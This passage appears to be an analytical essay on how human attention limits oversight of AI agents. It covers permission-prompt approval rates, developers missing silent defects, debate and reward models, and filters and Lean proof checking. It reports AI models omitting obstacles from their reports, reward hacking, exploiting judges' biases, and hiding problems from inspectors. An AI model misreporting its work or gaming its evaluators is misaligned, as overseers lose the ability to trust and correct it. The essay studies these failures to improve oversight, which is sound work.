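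The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.) The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89 per cent of the same ones. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

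| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, the pair would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone.

Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed about 83 per cent of the planted commands even early on.

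The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have checked more carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and the experiment did not measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. I would be surprised if these limitations reversed a result as lopsided as 800 to 6, but 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own projects.

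In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone is weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of the commands were fine. Users' settings are stronger evidence. At some point 62 per cent of users had either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic also re-graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

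### How developers ration their checking

Approving commands is only one way to oversee an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, twelve of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, agreed a plan with it, and split the work into pieces small enough to review. They rarely watched it work. When it had finished, they relied on four shortcuts:

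- treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done;
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimming the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd;
- trusting the agent on subjects they did not know.

The developers also put more effort into checking when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues explain this with Simon's idea of bounded rationality. It also fits the theory of rational inattention, in which people look hardest where mistakes are likely and costly. The fourth shortcut fits that theory less well, since it means people check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews may understate how hard it is to oversee agents that work for hours.

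*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such checking works. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds, so a charge followed by an equal refund left a balance instead of zero. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

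Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

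### Attention, skill, authority and motive

More time would have helped with only some of these failures. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. One interviewed developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". That developer gave the code plenty of attention but may not have known enough to judge it.

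An overseer may also notice a problem but lack the authority to act on it, like a caseworker who needs a manager's signature to depart from the system's recommendation. Or she may have little motive to look for problems, especially if her employer measures her by the number of cases she closes. One participant in the programming study said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve as much effort. Anthropic's testers may have felt the same, which would help explain why so many approved a dangerous command early in a session. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is better evidence of failing attention than those early approvals are.

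The AI Act deals with skill and authority explicitly, by requiring competence, training and the power to override. It covers attention and motive only through general terms such as "support". A deployer could therefore train its overseers well, give them a stop button, and still assign them more cases than they can read.

### Fewer and better checks

Someone who believes in human oversight can accept all this and reply that the checks were badly designed. People may do much better with a few decisions that matter and that they can understand. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes the whole task before work starts, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. The higher rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it does not show that they would catch a dangerous one, because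 they may reject plans over taste or a change of mind.

*Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence that people can improve. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may account for part of the gain, because every participant received the feedback. Participants' confidence stayed about as high as before.

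A visible failure also seemed to make participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, an overseer who rarely sees errors will soon stop looking for them.

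None of these studies tested the reply directly, by giving overseers a few important decisions and measuring what they caught. Fewer decisions would give a reviewer more time for each. With one hour for 200 approvals, she has 18 seconds for each, and with ten she has six minutes. But someone or something has to choose the ten, and no person will see a dangerous action among the other 190. Anthropic leaves most of this choice to its automated check, which meets Simon's condition as long as people used to read the prompts it replaces. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

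Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to make the remaining checks work better. Overseers could record their own view before they see the agent's, review related changes together, take breaks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Organisations could make sure that whoever approves an output does not benefit from approving it. They could also plant known errors, or "canaries", to see whether overseers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

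Canaries would help with the enforcement problem that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the right answer to a planted case is known in advance. A regulator could ask a deployer what share of planted errors its overseers catch at their normal workload, both at the start of a shift and at the end. The caseworker with 400 cases a day would then have evidence that she needs more time. But every planted case uses some of the attention it is meant to measure, and employers could use the results to judge staff rather than to fix their workload. Overseers might also learn to recognise the planted errors and still miss the real ones.

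## Can AI systems reduce the attention that oversight needs?

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems well when human judgement is too scarce, or too weak, to assess everything they do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be trained on how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every practice run, so designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt can score well by hiding the mess under a rug.

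Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the robot a thorough evaluation of only a small fraction of its runs and letting it learn which easily observed signals predict that evaluation. They also considered having a person check risky actions in advance, but noted that there might be too many actions to check, or that they might happen too fast.

The user in this example could judge any one cleaning job, given enough time. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the more central case, in which AI systems take many actions and people could eventually understand each one but don't have time to understand them all. People may be unable to judge other outputs, however long they look. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike pointed out that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably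 evaluate does not rise as AI improves. Hiring a second reviewer helps with a shortage of time, but a reviewer who knows no more than the first does little about a shortage of ability.

### Learning from a few judgements

Amodei was also among the researchers who soon tried a version of the robot proposal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model, which learns to predict people's judgements and then stands in for them during training. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model assigned each clip a total reward, *R*, and turned the two totals into a prediction:

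*P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))*

If the predicted rewards total 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73 per cent of the time. If she chooses B, training adjusts the model to give that choice a higher probability. Meanwhile, the agent learns to earn higher predicted rewards, and people compare new clips of its behaviour.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the 700 took less than an hour of someone's time. The seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring formula, from 900 comparisons. In all, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions with their environments.

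But the judgements had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the beginning, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The method also addresses only the shortage of time. A person can recognise a backflip in two seconds, but a reviewer may study a change to a program for an hour without noticing that it creates a security flaw.

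### Critics, smaller parts and debates

An AI critic reads another system's output and points out flaws. This saves time because a reviewer can usually confirm a bug on a named line faster than she can find one. It can also partly make up for a lack of ability, when she can follow the explanation of a bug she would have missed. But the critic has to improve as the system it criticises does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models wrote outputs that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. False criticisms take up attention too, as curl's maintainers found with reports of flaws that did not exist.

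Another method splits a task into parts that people can check. *Reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight* gives the example of OpenAI's work on summarising books, in which people judged a summary of a whole book much faster using summaries of its sections. Suppose a 300-page novel has 30 chapters, and a model summarises each in half a page. A reviewer can then judge the book's summary against 15 pages of chapter summaries. To check every chapter summary as well, she would have to read the whole novel, so she saves time only by trusting most of them. Checking three would bring her reading to 45 pages. She could still miss a clue in chapter 2 that matters only in chapter 28, because the summaries of both chapters might leave it out.

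In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge might have to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation. The other, Bob, accepts it or points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation made of simple logical steps, the judge needs at most

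*bits read = log₂(number of steps) + 3*

With about a million steps, that is 23 bits, of which the judge needs 20 to read which step Bob named and three to check it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a related version that extends oversight to computations the judge could not feasibly carry out. In theory, then, debate helps with both shortages. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Bob finds any error and that the judge checks the disputed step perfectly. They also count bits rather than minutes. And few people would know how to reduce an asylum claim to logical steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says that the best earlier protocol works for problems that split into parts in a sufficiently stable way, meaning roughly that small errors in the parts do not overturn the answer to the whole.

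In early experiments with people, debate often failed to make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts. More recently, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent, whereas a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

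Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and roughly half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. In the basic version, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

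The debates clearly changed minds in the right direction, but the percentages imply that only 92 people judged the basic debates, so their score of 57.6 per cent is not reliably better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Small groups reached 65.3 per cent when they voted and gave more weight to confident members, but this multiplied the attention used because every member had to read the debate. Even for one person, reading 600 words takes two or three minutes, while choosing between two statements takes seconds. In this experiment, debate made up for some of the judges' lack of knowledge by using more of their time.

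### Charging for an overseer's time

An organisation can choose more carefully which judgements to ask people for, instead of making each one better or less demanding. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats the oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating attention, including when an agent should stop and ask a person.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask*, modeled when an agent that lacks a piece of information should ask a person for it. Suppose a manager has several agents, each handling a purchase, and one doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders. The agent can search those records, ask the manager, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The manager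 is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Wang, Liu and Wang add up the costs of delays, searches, interruptions and answers, and look for the policy with the lowest total.

Answering one agent makes the others wait. Wang and colleagues define the "pairwise price of shared attention" as the extra expected cost when two tasks share one person instead of having one each. If only the manager can supply the answers and the agents have nothing else to do, the price is

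*price = smaller of the two costs of delay per period / chance that the manager is available*

Suppose each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, and the overseer is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2. The policy takes these added penalties into account whenever it decides whether an agent should ask, whereas the senders in Falkinger's model faced no such penalty.

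In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible. It was 18 to 31 per cent lower than under three simple rules, such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. Much of that reduction came from making sensible choices about each task separately. Using the prices lowered the cost by only 1.1 per cent compared with a policy that made those choices but ignored the queue for the manager. In a separate simulation with 48 tasks, the reduction was 12.1 per cent.

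Wang and colleagues also tested the policy with language-model agents on sets of four purchases. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, agents using the policy asked 3.0 questions per set and cost 11.2 per cent less than agents using the policy that ignored the queue, which asked 4.0. When searching was expensive and the person was always available, the policy saved nothing.

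One result is that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can work while it waits. A good agent therefore does not always ask as little as possible. In one example, asking at once raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent, but it is still the better choice.

These tests used a script in place of a person that always gave the right answer and never got tired. The agents could also identify what information they were missing, but an agent that has not noticed its mistake will not ask about it, however easy it is to ask.

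### What a filter misses

To catch such mistakes, an overseer has to check actions that no agent asked about. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, four of them harmful, and a reviewer has time to check 120. If she picks them at random, she checks on average 6 per cent of the harmful actions, or about one every four days.

Suppose an AI filter flags 100 actions a day, including 90 per cent of the harmful ones. The reviewer checks all 100. Her workday is no shorter, but on average she sees 3.6 of the day's four harmful actions, fifteen times as many as before. She still has to recognise them among about 96 harmless ones. If she did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, she would stop one harmful action about every two days.

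She can use her 20 remaining checks to look for what the filter missed. The 1,900 unflagged actions contain 0.4 harmful ones a day on average, so 20 random checks a day would find one about every 240 days. If the filter caught only half the harm, she would find one about every 48 days. She would therefore need months to tell a good filter from a poor one. She can't judge the filter by the number of harmful actions it flagged, because she doesn't know how many there were in total.

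She could learn faster by running a few hundred known harmful actions through the filter, which takes little of her time once someone has collected them. But this measures only how well the filter catches kinds of harm people have already thought of.

### What a proof checker saves

Mathematicians have something better than a filter, because a program can completely check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, and the model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

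About 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. These figures may be shares of problems rather than papers, because *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counted 162 checked manuscripts, which is 44 per cent of the 372 problems but only 22 per cent of the 722 papers.

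Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to check a paper by hand, but only one hour to read the formal statement of what it proves. A hundred papers would take her 2,000 hours without Lean. If 45 of the papers have Lean proofs, she needs 1,145 hours, 1,100 of them for the other 55 papers.

That one hour matters because Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the original problem. If someone accidentally adds an assumption that nothing can satisfy, Lean will accept a valid but uninformative proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. People also have to work out which results matter and how they relate to earlier work. The model had needed only about three hours of computing per result.

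This is probably the most favourable case for automated checking. A caseworker who reviews asylum recommendations, by contrast, has no formal definition of a correct decision that a program could check them against.

### Where AI systems differ from Simon's organisations

An AI agent that reports on its own work acts as one of Simon's information condensers, and it may leave out what matters. Foster notes that people cannot read an agent's long record in full, so they depend on such summaries. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who read only the final message could think the job was done.

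Human subordinates also omit bad news, and an agent usually leaves a more complete record than they do. A second model can compare that record with the agent's summary at little cost. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. These remedies seem good enough for omissions that someone has thought to test for. For other omissions, the overseer is in the same position as the reviewer with 20 spare checks.

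A more serious difference is that the producer may gain by misleading the reader, as Shubik's swindler did. An AI system can gain this way if its training rewards people's approval. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when AI systems exploit a judge's biases.

Debate is a partial answer, because the judge does not have to trust either side. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. Amodei and colleagues thought that occasional thorough inspections would remove the advantage of hiding a mess. Both approaches rely on someone finding the deception and reporting it, but two copies of the same model may share a blind spot, and an inspector may not look where the mess is hidden.

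Simon expected computers to do much of the reading, but the managers he wrote about could not buy more machine reading whenever they needed it. Organisations now can, and this may be the biggest change in their favour. But additional machine readers are not necessarily independent of one another. When Carro and colleagues enlarged panels of AI judges from three to seven, accuracy did not reliably improve. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer 26 per cent of the time when they were right, but only 18 per cent of the time when they were wrong. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Deutsch's case for redundancy therefore still applies, as long as the second reader differs from the first.

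Responsibility is harder to delegate to an AI system. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the correctness of ten AI-generated proofs that the company published in August. They had good grounds for this because they had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean. A manager who relies on a colleague's digest can hold the colleague to account for a bad omission, but an AI system has no job or licence to lose.

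People can be responsible for more than they read. Ministers have long answered for files they never read, and a company that supplies an AI system can be held to account much as a colleague can. But people need some basis for relying on an AI system, such as evidence of how often it fails, and someone has to take the time to examine that evidence.
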